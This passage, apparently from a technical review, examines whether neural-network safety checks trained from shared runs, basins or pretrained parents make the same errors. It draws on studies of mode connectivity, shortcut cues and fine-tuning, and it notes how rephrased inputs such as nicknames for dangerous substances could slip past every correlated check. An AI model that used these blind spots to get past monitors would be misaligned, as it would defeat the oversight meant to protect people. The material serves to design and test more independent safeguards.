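When labelled data is available, Gorbett and colleagues measure the share of the better check's misses that the other check exposes by disagreeing. This share is 1 − J/min(p₁, p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and J is the rate at which both checks miss. For two checks with miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, it is about 67%. It averaged about 40% in their tests, which read verdicts from the internal activity of pairs of language models. Diversity is only part of what makes an ensemble accurate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) recounts a 2003 comparison by Kuncheva and Whitaker, which found that many diversity measures tracked ensemble accuracy only imperfectly.

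## How far do models from one region differ in their predictions?

Networks drawn from around one trained network agree more often than separately trained networks do, and they seem to share more errors too. The size of the difference depends mainly on how much training the networks have in common. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and researchers usually reported accuracy or disagreement rates instead of how often networks were wrong on the same inputs, so working out what the results imply for safety checks takes some arithmetic.

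### Checkpoints, local samples and separate runs

By 2019, deep ensembles were regularly beating Bayesian methods that had a better theoretical grounding. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) suspected that the Bayesian methods explored only the neighbourhood of one solution, where all the networks compute nearly the same function. To test this, they trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which reached test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

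Checkpoints from a single training run turned out to be similar both in their weights and in their predictions. Networks from separate runs had almost perpendicular weights, and any two of them disagreed about as often as any other two. Fort and colleagues also drew local samples around the end point of each run, in four ways:

- moving the weights some distance in a random direction;
- switching off a random share of the neurons, a technique called dropout;
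- drawing each weight from its own bell curve, fitted to its values late in training, which is close to a simple form of SWAG;
- drawing all the weights together from a Gaussian that keeps only the main directions in which they had recently moved.

A two-dimensional map was then plotted, with networks that make similar predictions placed close together. Every local sample landed near the run it came from, and none overlapped with another run, even though some had moved a long way in weight space. A method closer to snapshot ensembles, which raises and lowers the learning rate in 50-epoch cycles within one run, did well, but networks from different cycles still differed significantly less than separately trained ones on both CIFAR sets.

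Fort and colleagues built a low-loss path between two separate solutions for the 71% classifier and compared the networks along it with the two endpoints. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed, and the endpoints were still different functions. A low-loss region can therefore contain very different networks, but sampling around one solution does not reach them.

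### Diversity at a given accuracy

Since disagreement also rises when a network gets worse, Fort and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against its disagreement with a baseline network, after dividing the disagreement by the network's error rate. They added two reference curves. The upper one shows how often two networks would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated:

d = (1 − a\*)a + (1 − a)a\* + (1 − a\*)(1 − a) · (C − 2)/(C − 1)

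Here a\* is the baseline's accuracy, a is the other network's accuracy, and C is the number of classes. The first two terms cover images that exactly one network gets right. The last covers images that both networks get wrong but label differently, assuming all wrong labels are equally likely. Fort and colleagues call this the best case, although two networks that tended to make mistakes on different images would disagree more often.

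The lower curve describes a network that is just the baseline with some of its answers changed at random:

d = (C − 1)(a\* − a)/(Ca\* − 1)

Such a network gains diversity only by losing accuracy. The local samples showed a similar trade-off, whereas separately trained networks were both accurate and different from the baseline. The gap between the two groups was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks. But the separately trained networks still fell short of the upper curve, so separate training does not make predictions uncorrelated.

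### From disagreement to shared errors

Garipov and colleagues made a more exact comparison possible by measuring how often two 164-layer ResNets gave different answers on the CIFAR-100 test images, both when the networks were trained separately and when they came from one run of fast geometric ensembling. The first two rows of the table are their measurements. The remaining rows are calculated from them and do not appear in their paper.

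| | Separately trained pair | Pair from one fast geometric run |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Disagreement rate | 19.97% | 14.57% |
| Disagreement rate if uncorrelated | 38.3% | 39.1% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, at least | 11.5% | 14.7% |
| Error correlation, at least | 0.41 | 0.58 |

Rearranging the formula for two checks' disagreement rate, D = p₁ + p₂ − 2J, gives the minimum joint error rate, J, from their individual error rates, p₁ and p₂. The separately trained networks each have an error rate of 21.5% and disagree 19.97% of the time, so their minimum is (43 − 19.97)/2, or 11.5%. The fast geometric pair has error rates that add up to 44% and disagrees 14.57% of the time, so its minimum is (44 − 14.57)/2, or 14.7%.

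In both pairs, the two networks' errors are therefore far from independent. When one of the two separately trained networks gets an image wrong, the other does too at least 54% of the time. For the pair from one run, the figure is at least 67%.

These are minimums, so they do not strictly prove that the pair from one run has more joint errors. With 100 classes, two networks can give different wrong answers for an image, and every such image raises the true joint error rate above the minimum. The separately trained pair would have to give different wrong answers on at least 6.4% more of the images to match the other pair's joint errors. Two checks that can only flag a case or let it pass cannot disagree and both be wrong about a harmful case, so for such checks the minimum would be the exact rate.

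### Why the fast ensemble can still be more accurate

Despite the extra overlap, fast geometric ensembling often gives better accuracy for the same amount of training. Garipov and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble at one, two and three times the cost of training a single network. At the larger budgets, they ran the fast method two or three times from different random starts and combined all the resulting networks. These are the test error rates for the ResNet:

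| Training budget | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, fast geometric | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, fast geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 21.5% | 20.2% | 4.72% | 4.54% |
| Two networks | 19.04% | 18.67% | 4.10% | 4.21% |
| Three networks | 18.59% | 18.21% | 3.77% | 3.98% |

The fast method does better on CIFAR-100 because it produces six networks with the amount of training normally needed for one. If the true correlations equal the minimums in the earlier table, then by Kish's formula six networks from one fast run are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, while two separately trained networks, which take twice as much training, are equivalent to about 1.4. On CIFAR-10, separate training was already better when there was enough training for two networks.

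The advantage in accuracy comes from averaging, so it does not necessarily apply to checks in which any member can raise an alarm. But if a team has the budget for only one training run, even partly redundant members can catch something that a single network would miss.

Garipov and colleagues also sampled networks from a path between two separately trained ResNets. An ensemble of 50 networks spaced evenly along the path had an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for an ensemble of the two endpoints and 21.01% for an ensemble of three separately trained networks. Sampling the path therefore reduced error about as much as training one more network. The networks along the path tended to be overconfident, and correcting for that reduced the ensemble's error to 20.7%.

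### Measuring an ensemble in separately trained networks

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a general measure. The deep ensemble equivalent of an ensemble is the number of separately trained networks that would perform equally well:

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_deep(l) ≥ CLL(k)

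Here k is the number of members in the ensemble under test, and l is the size of the deep ensemble. CLL, the calibrated log-likelihood, is the average logarithm of the probability that an ensemble assigns to the correct class, after one overall adjustment to the ensemble's confidence. The measure interpolates between whole numbers, so an ensemble can be equivalent to 2.5 networks.

On the CIFAR datasets, the value of snapshot ensembles grew almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG levelled off, and methods that add random noise to a single trained network, such as dropout, did even worse. Many popular methods needed dozens of members to match a handful of separately trained networks. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles also levelled off, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of learning rates.

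The comparison holds the number of members fixed, not the training compute, so it does not contradict the fast method's better results when training compute is limited. It also measures the benefit of averaging, which a team can get without a second network. On ImageNet, a single network that averaged its predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image performed close to a deep ensemble of the same size. Those copies are not separate checks, so a high deep ensemble equivalent is not evidence that members fail separately.

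### How good can an ensemble from one basin be?

The early results left open whether networks in one basin have to be similar or whether the usual methods simply fail to find different ones. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tried to build the best ensemble they could under the condition that all its members lie in one basin. For five-member ensembles of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they used three methods:

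1. **Continue one run.** Train a network for 190 epochs, then hold the learning rate constant and save another network after every further 190 epochs.
2. **Split one run early.** Train for 40 epochs, make copies, and train each copy for 150 more epochs with the examples in a different order.
3. **Split and distil.** Split the run in the same way, but also train a deep ensemble separately. Each copy then learns partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating the output probabilities of one member of the deep ensemble. Imitation has a weight of 0.8 in the loss and the labels a weight of 0.2.

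To confirm that the members shared a basin, Lion and colleagues averaged the weights of all five in random proportions. Accuracy fell by 68 points for a deep ensemble but did not fall for the other three ensembles. The "gain" column below is the ensemble's accuracy minus its members' average accuracy.

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.7 points |
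| Deep ensemble, with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.2 points |
| One basin, continued run | – | 74.95% | – |
| One basin, early split | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.4 points |
| One basin, early split with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.2 points |

The first two single-basin ensembles had as much training as the deep ensemble, so less training does not explain why they did worse. With distillation, the single-basin ensemble came within 0.6 points of the deep ensemble. Lion and colleagues conclude that a basin contains enough diversity to rival separate runs, but that this diversity is hard to find without using other basins.

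The accuracies of the individual members support a weaker conclusion. Distillation raised the average member's accuracy by 1.8 points and the ensemble's by 1.6, so the whole improvement came from better members, not from a larger gain from combining them. To test whether distillation simply makes networks better, Lion and colleagues also applied it to a deep ensemble. That ensemble improved by only 0.3 points, so they infer that the single-basin ensemble must have benefited from knowledge of other basins. But the deep ensemble's members also improved, and combining them added less than it had before distillation.

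Comparing ensembles whose members are equally accurate is a fairer test of diversity. The single-basin ensemble had 69% of the deep ensemble's gain with distillation and 51% without it. This suggests that one basin can hold more varied networks than ordinary training finds there, but not networks as varied as those from separate runs. For a team that wants redundant checks, the distilled ensemble is less attractive than its accuracy suggests. It also saves no training, because distillation requires training the deep ensemble first.

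With vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a deep ensemble scored 59.88%, an early split 57.81%, and an early split with distillation 58.70%. Distillation therefore closed less than half of the gap between the early split and the deep ensemble, compared with about three quarters for the ResNet.

### How early the runs separate

Lion and colleagues found more diversity near one solution than Fort and colleagues did, partly because they split their runs early instead of sampling around finished networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a network loses the chance to reach a different basin during training. They copied a 20-layer ResNet at different points in training, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both networks on identical batches. At the start, changing a single weight was enough to send the two into different basins. The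 same changes had a much smaller effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, it took changes about a tenth the size of the network's initial random weights to produce any barrier between the two.

Networks that ended up in the same basin still differed somewhat in their internal activity. For the ResNets, combining the original with the altered copy helped more when their activity differed more. This did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so a larger internal difference does not reliably predict a better ensemble.

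Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small transformers, with 0.8 million to 170 million weights, to predict text one byte at a time. They copied each network partway through training and trained the copy on the remaining text in a different order. They measured diversity as spread, the average loss of the ensemble members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Spread is zero when the members always agree.

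| Share of training in common | Spread, compared with separate runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

The ranges cover six model sizes. If R is the share of the spread that remains, b the amount of training before the split and T the total, the results roughly follow

1 − R ≈ 0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

By this formula, a pair that splits halfway through training loses about 63% of its spread and saves only a quarter of the compute. A pair that splits with 10% of training left loses about 82%.

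This formula also comes close to the ResNet results of Lion and colleagues, although they trained on images, used five-member ensembles and measured accuracy instead of loss. Based on when those runs split, the formula predicts that the ensembles would keep 71% of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10, 57% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They actually kept 72%, 51% and 54%. The vision transformers kept less than predicted on all three datasets, for example 49% instead of 68% on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, but both sets of results show that even a modest amount of shared training substantially reduces an ensemble's gain.

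Methods that save compute or memory by sharing weights between models make their predictions differ even less. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA add-ons for the same late checkpoint, the spread was two to four times smaller than when they continued training all the weights. The members of a BatchEnsemble share one set of weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. The 2026 paper *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested four such members on handwritten digits and found that they almost never disagreed, unlike the members of a deep ensemble.

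Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded late-splitting copies for disagreeing, which raised the spread of their predictions by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But most of the new disagreement came from new errors. The individual networks got worse, which cancelled between 93% and 106% of the benefit of the greater spread.

Separately trained language models also become more alike as they grow. In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, including Pythia, a tenfold increase in size reduced the spread by 17% to 37%. The error that remained after combining the models fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the total error. The results on shared training are less certain because they rest on one original run and one separate run per model size, and the largest model is tiny by current standards. Spread is also an average over ordinary text, so it could miss a rare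 kind of input on which all the copies fail.

### Why position in weight space cannot settle independence

In all these experiments, networks in one basin were more alike than networks from separate runs. But as a very small network shows, a team can't judge how alike two checks are from their positions in weight space, because neurons have no natural order.

Two networks separated by a barrier can still make exactly the same errors when used as checks. For example, a network with two non-negative inputs, x₁ and x₂, can compute x₁ − x₂ with two hidden neurons. One passes on x₁ with an outgoing weight of 1, and the other passes on x₂ with an outgoing weight of −1. Swapping the two neurons along with their connections gives a network with different weights that still computes x₁ − x₂. Halfway along the straight line between these networks, both neurons receive the average of x₁ and x₂, and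 both outgoing weights are zero, the average of 1 and −1. The network at that midpoint outputs zero for every input, which creates the barrier.

When Theus and colleagues aligned two separately trained image transformers, the two models ended up in one basin but disagreed exactly as often as before. This is better evidence than the distillation experiment that a single basin can contain two networks that differ as much as networks from separate runs.

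In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering neurons would usually bring separately trained networks into the same basin. If this were true for whole groups of networks, every deep ensemble would have an equivalent within a single basin. Tests have given mixed results. When Lion and colleagues reordered the members of their CIFAR-100 deep ensembles to match one reference network, averaging all the weights still reduced accuracy by 45 points. When they matched all the members to one another, the drop was still 41 points. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering did not lower the barriers between their diverging copies. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still succeed.

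*Beyond Structural Symmetries*, a 2026 paper, describes recent work in which models tended to become linearly connected as they got wider, without any reordering of their neurons. It explains that the two networks use largely separate directions within each layer, so averaging their weights works much like averaging their predictions. If so, two very wide networks could be joined by a straight low-loss path without being similar, because they interfere so little with each other.

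Distance between weights is no more reliable than connectivity. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found simple networks that were linearly connected even though their weights were almost perpendicular, and deeper networks that had similar weights but a barrier between them. In the fine-tuned language models that Kwok and colleagues tested, distance had little or no relation to barrier height.

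Sharing a basin is informative mainly when it results from shared training, because the training makes the networks alike. Reordering neurons can put two networks with no shared history in the same basin. A team therefore has to test its models' errors directly unless it knows how the models were made, in which case it learns little more from whether they share a basin.

Hepburn and colleagues counted how often two networks gave the same wrong answer on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and satellite images. Pairs from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than pairs from different basins, even though the two networks in each pair were trained on separate parts of the data.

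## Do connected models rely on the same cues?

Two models can get equal scores on a test while relying on different cues, the input features they use to reach their answers, as long as those features nearly always occur together in the test data. Suppose that almost every harmful request in a team's test set both names a dangerous substance and states a wish to hurt someone. A check that responds only to the name will then flag nearly all the same harmful requests as one that responds only to the stated wish. A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it.

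Checks that use the same cue all fail when it is missing. Suppose that, in use, 3% of harmful requests use a nickname for the substance instead of its name and, independently, 3% leave the wish unstated. If both checks respond to names, 3% of harmful requests will get past both. If one responds to names and the other to stated wishes, only 0.09% will. Both pairs get the same score on the original test.

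If networks from one basin tend to use the same cues, that would help explain why they share more mistakes, as Hepburn and colleagues found. Several studies support this idea, but a low-loss path between two models is weaker evidence of a shared cue than it may seem.

### One hundred models with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* how much models with the same score can differ. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times by continuing its training on a new task. In this task, MNLI, the model must classify whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

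On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is word overlap, which means answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Guessing would score 50%. The results also varied between types of sentence:

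| Grammar that the shortcut ignores | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed made a large difference for four of the five types, but even the best model got only 4% of the passive pairs right. Any two of the 100 models must therefore share errors on at least 92% of those pairs. For swapped subjects and objects, two average models each miss 81% of the pairs, so they share errors on at least 62%.

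The models also shared many errors on the ordinary test. All 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong, about a third of an average model's errors, although McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the official answers are questionable. Two models agreed on 93.1% of pairs on average. Since each model was wrong on about 16% of pairs, two models were both wrong on at least 12.5% of the test on average, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore at least 0.74. Changing the fine-tuning seed changed how much the models relied on word overlap, but they still shared most of their errors on the ordinary test.

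### Barriers between models with different shortcuts

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether loss barriers could sort the same 100 models by shortcut. For each pair of models, they measured the MNLI loss on 512 ordinary test examples at regular intervals along the straight line between the two models' weights.

The loss barrier compares points on the line only with the two endpoints. If the loss first falls and then rises again along the way, the barrier can be zero even though there is a bump in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

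CG(w₁, w₂) = max B(γw₁ + (1 − γ)w₂, βw₁ + (1 − β)w₂)

Here B is the loss barrier between two points, and the maximum is over all γ and β between 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm then grouped models with small gaps between them.

It found two clusters, with low loss on most lines within a cluster and clear barriers between the two.

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
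| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Even the best model in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on the word-overlap pairs. Models with the same pretrained parent had therefore ended up in different basins when only their seeds differed, and the basin predicted how heavily a model relied on word overlap. This was unexpected, because Neyshabur and colleagues had found in 2020 that image classifiers fine-tuned from one parent were linearly connected. Neuron order does not seem to explain the barriers, because when Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would match the models better, the best match left every neuron in place.

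Models in the larger cluster tended to use a shortcut of their own, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. For example, they would take "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept". This shortcut requires some grasp of grammar, and models in the smaller cluster relied on it less. One check from each cluster might therefore miss fewer of the same cases than two from the same cluster, as in Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods. The gain would probably be small, though, because none of the 100 models was right on more than 24% of the pairs that expose the clause shortcut.

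More training did not reliably move models out of the cluster with the worse shortcut. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 models on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre.

Other results make the link between basins and shortcuts less certain. On the question task, the two clusters differed by 7 standard deviations on the ordinary test but by only 2.4 on the test designed to expose shortcuts, so the basins may have reflected the models' overall quality more than which cues they used. On a third task, judging grammar, one of 48 models fell outside the main cluster, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar material. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. The distance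 between weights also separated the BERT clusters well, although it is an unreliable guide in other models.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) traced the difference to the later layers of BERT. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another. Joining the models in the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy. Joining them later reduced it significantly, but only when one model came from the best ten and the other from the worst ten.

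Both the barrier measurements and these joins need only ordinary test data, so a team could learn that two checks work differently before anyone has identified a shortcut. The team would still need a test set like HANS to find out which check relies on the more harmful shortcut.

### Images with planted cues

Juneja and colleagues had to infer the shortcuts from their models' errors. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues instead planted cues in images so that they could remove or change the cues.

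They first defined what it means for two models to use the same cues. Their definition treats each image as the product of independent factors, such as an object's shape and the background. A model is invariant to a factor if setting that factor to random values leaves its average loss unchanged:

L(D) = average over α of L(D with the factor set to α)

Here L is the model's loss, D is the dataset, and α runs over the factor's possible values. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors. By this definition, a model that classifies animals by their shape and one that classifies them by the background are dissimilar, even if they have the same score.

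Mechanistically similar models rely on the same cues, but they can still make different mistakes. If two models use only the background, both will do badly when the backgrounds are misleading. On ordinary images, however, one might confuse snow with sand while the other confuses grass with leaves.

In the simplest of the three datasets, each CIFAR-10 photograph contains a 3-by-3-pixel square whose position depends on the correct class. Networks readily learn this cue rather than the picture. In the second, the colour and position of a square indicate the CIFAR-100 class. In the third, each photograph has a picture of clothing attached, with a different type of clothing for each class of photograph. Lubana and colleagues trained some networks with these cues and some without, then compared their accuracy after removing the cue, randomising it, or keeping it while replacing the photograph.

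On the straight line between a network that used the cue and one that used the photograph, they found no low-loss path, even after reordering the neurons. Curved low-loss paths were easy to find, using the formula

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where training adjusts only θ, as in the one-bend method. One low-loss region can therefore contain networks that use entirely different cues. The networks along these curves responded differently when the cue changed, and a curve that had low loss on one version of the images could have high loss on another.

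The results for BERT suggest caution about drawing an ensemble from the path between two separately trained networks. Juneja and colleagues found curves between their two clusters on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the loss on the word-overlap pairs rose to a peak. Networks from the middle of such a path could depend on the shortcut more than the endpoints do.

### How a cue survives fine-tuning

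Lubana and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a cue. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images, 60% to 90% of which contained the square, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. The table gives test accuracy for networks originally trained with the square in 80% of images. In the last column, "accuracy" is how often the network predicted the class indicated by the square when the photograph showed a different class. Random guessing gives 10%.

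| Fine-tuning method | No square | Square in its usual place | Square in a random place | Photograph replaced, square kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, low learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| All weights, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| New output layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| New output layer, then all weights | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
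| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the network had 69.9% accuracy on clean images, which suggests that it had learned to use the photograph. But when the photograph and the square conflicted, it still followed the square 90.9% of the time. If a team fine-tuned five checks this way from one parent that relied on such a cue, a test on clean images would not reveal that all five could fail together.

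In a related experiment with longer fine-tuning, networks trained at low and medium learning rates usually remained linearly connected to their parent and kept responding to the square. With a high learning rate, a barrier separated the network from its parent, and the network no longer depended on the square. Lubana and colleagues warn that such a high rate is likely to destroy much of what the network learned in pretraining, so that fine-tuning needs nearly as much data as training from scratch.

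Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier. It minimises the sum of three terms:

L_clean(θ) + average over t of |1 − L_cue((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)| + (1/K) · Σ ‖aₖ − bₖ‖²

1. The first term is the ordinary loss of the new network θ on clean images.
2. The second pushes the loss on images with the cue towards 1 at points on the line between θ and the original network θ_C, mostly near the middle. This creates the barrier.
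3. The third compares the network's average internal activity for each of the K classes on images with the cue (aₖ) and without it (bₖ), and makes the two more alike.

This nearly eliminated reliance on the square on CIFAR-10 but worked less well on CIFAR-100. With the same 80% share of cues, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 34.6% without the cue and 23.0% when the cue was random, so the network still used the cue.

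Lubana and colleagues also removed one term at a time. Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-100 network followed the cue in 95.1% of conflicts, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the square in a random place was still 66.3%, so much of the effect there came from the third term. When they removed the third term, the network trained on the dataset with clothing pictures reached 71.3% accuracy without the clothing cue but only 20.1% with it, because it had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. Moving a network across a barrier therefore made it different from its parent but not necessarily more reliable.

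A team could use this method to build a second check that avoids a known shortcut in the first. The method requires examples known to lack the shortcut, so the team must already have some idea of what the shortcut is.

### What a straight path implies

From these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for changes such as reordering neurons.

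Under the conjecture, networks that are not linearly connected must be mechanistically dissimilar, but linearly connected networks may be dissimilar too.

Lubana and colleagues give linear models as an exception. Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂, and in all the training data x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer, y. The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. A point on the straight line between them computes

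λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ = λy + (1 − λ)y = y

so the loss is zero all the way along. If x₁ later becomes unreliable, the first model fails and the second does not. As checks, these two linearly connected models would be an excellent pair.

For networks with one hidden layer, Lubana and colleagues prove that no straight low-loss path connects two models that use cues of different complexity. They measure complexity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. In their setting, loss can stay at zero along the line only if matching neurons switch on for the same inputs. Cues of different complexity require different switching patterns, and reordering the neurons cannot make them match.

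The theorem shows that certain dissimilar models cannot be linearly connected. Lubana and colleagues present this as verifying the conjecture in a simple case, but the conjecture runs in the opposite direction: models without a linear connection are dissimilar. The theorem is more useful than the conjecture to someone who finds a straight path between two models, because it rules out some differences between them. It does not rule out that the models rely on different cues of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues consider that case unlikely in practice, since training tends to make a network use every equally simple cue.

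Linearly connected networks can also succeed on different examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) includes experiments from 2022 in which many copies of a partly trained network continued training with the data in different orders. When the copies were made late enough in training, mixtures of their final weights had lower loss than the copies themselves. Yet for networks that did not fit the training data perfectly, the share of examples that every copy got right was substantially lower than the copies' average accuracy. This share was even lower for copies from different basins.

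Yunis concludes that linear connectivity is only loosely related to functional similarity. Counting the examples that all copies get right somewhat exaggerates the differences between them, because the count falls as copies are added. It also doesn't identify which cues the copies use. *Flat oceans* (2026) studies networks that share an early checkpoint, and separately measures how much the loss rises along the line between them and how far the outputs move from those of the endpoints.

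The conjecture is also hard to apply when a team finds a barrier, because the team may have missed the right alignment. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) summarises the 2023 work as showing that a missing linear connection indicates different cues, but this holds only after alignment. Lubana and colleagues tried reordering neurons and thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter. In the small language models of Theus and colleagues, however, rotations removed most of the barrier that remained after reordering. A barrier between two fine-tuned copies of one parent is better evidence of different cues, since their neurons start in the same order.

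| What a team finds | What it suggests about cues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier between two models fine-tuned from one parent | They may well use different cues | Which cues they use, and whether either is reliable |
| A barrier between separately trained models | Little, unless it remains after a thorough alignment | Whether a better alignment would remove it |
| A straight low-loss path between models that share training | They probably have cues in common | Whether they also use different cues of similar complexity |
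| A straight low-loss path that appears only after alignment | Cues of very different complexity are less likely | Whether the models use the same cues |
| A curved low-loss path only | Almost nothing | Whether the models share any cues |

None of these findings gives a joint miss rate. To estimate one, a team can take known harmful cases, change a suspected cue while keeping the harm, and count how often both checks miss the altered cases. For example, it could replace the names of dangerous substances with nicknames. This test covers only the cues someone thinks to change, so a barrier measurement can still be a useful hint that two checks differ in some other way.

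### How much depends on the parent

BERT's fine-tuning seed strongly affected its use of word overlap, but in other models the pretrained parent seems to matter more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the main test mixed the two groups.

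The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on the familiar kind of question was 89%, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. To compare the effects of chance in pretraining and in fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the data. Pretrained models that had given good or bad results before kept giving similar results, and the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for borderline models. Ten checks fine-tuned from one bad pretrained model would therefore all be weak on the same unfamiliar cases.

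The weakness lay in how the parent represented the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two bad models to reproduce a good model's internal activity, both before and during fine-tuning, and their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, even though they agreed with the good model more often on ordinary text. Two models can therefore agree more on ordinary inputs without generalising alike. The cities task is artificial, but copying internal activity also helped in two Pythia language models. The smaller one reached 40.3% accuracy on an unfamiliar two-step task, compared with 25.6% for a control that copied its own activity.

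Larger models may retain even more from pretraining. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that as language models grow, they tolerate larger random changes to their weights with almost no effect on performance. They argue that harmless fine-tuning within this stable region should preserve earlier capabilities. If so, it may also preserve earlier shortcuts, although they studied capabilities, not cues. Fine-tuning designed to do damage instead moves the weights in directions where performance collapses quickly.

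Pretraining a second parent with a new seed would avoid this inheritance, but the two parents may still turn out alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained language models gave to each next token (a word or part of a word). The models' predictions converged early in training and then diverged, and only the larger models converged again later. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so separately pretrained checks could still differ on unusual inputs. But two models can give a rare word different probabilities while using the same cues, so a team would still have to change the suspected cues and count how often both checks miss.

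## What happens to these ensembles when the inputs shift?

Replacing the names of dangerous substances with nicknames is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Shift matters more for a safety check than for most classifiers because the most important cases to catch are often unlike the check's training data. A team can collect thousands of ordinary harmful requests, but it has few examples of dangerous behaviour that no AI system has yet shown. A joint miss rate measured on known harmful cases may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on new ones.

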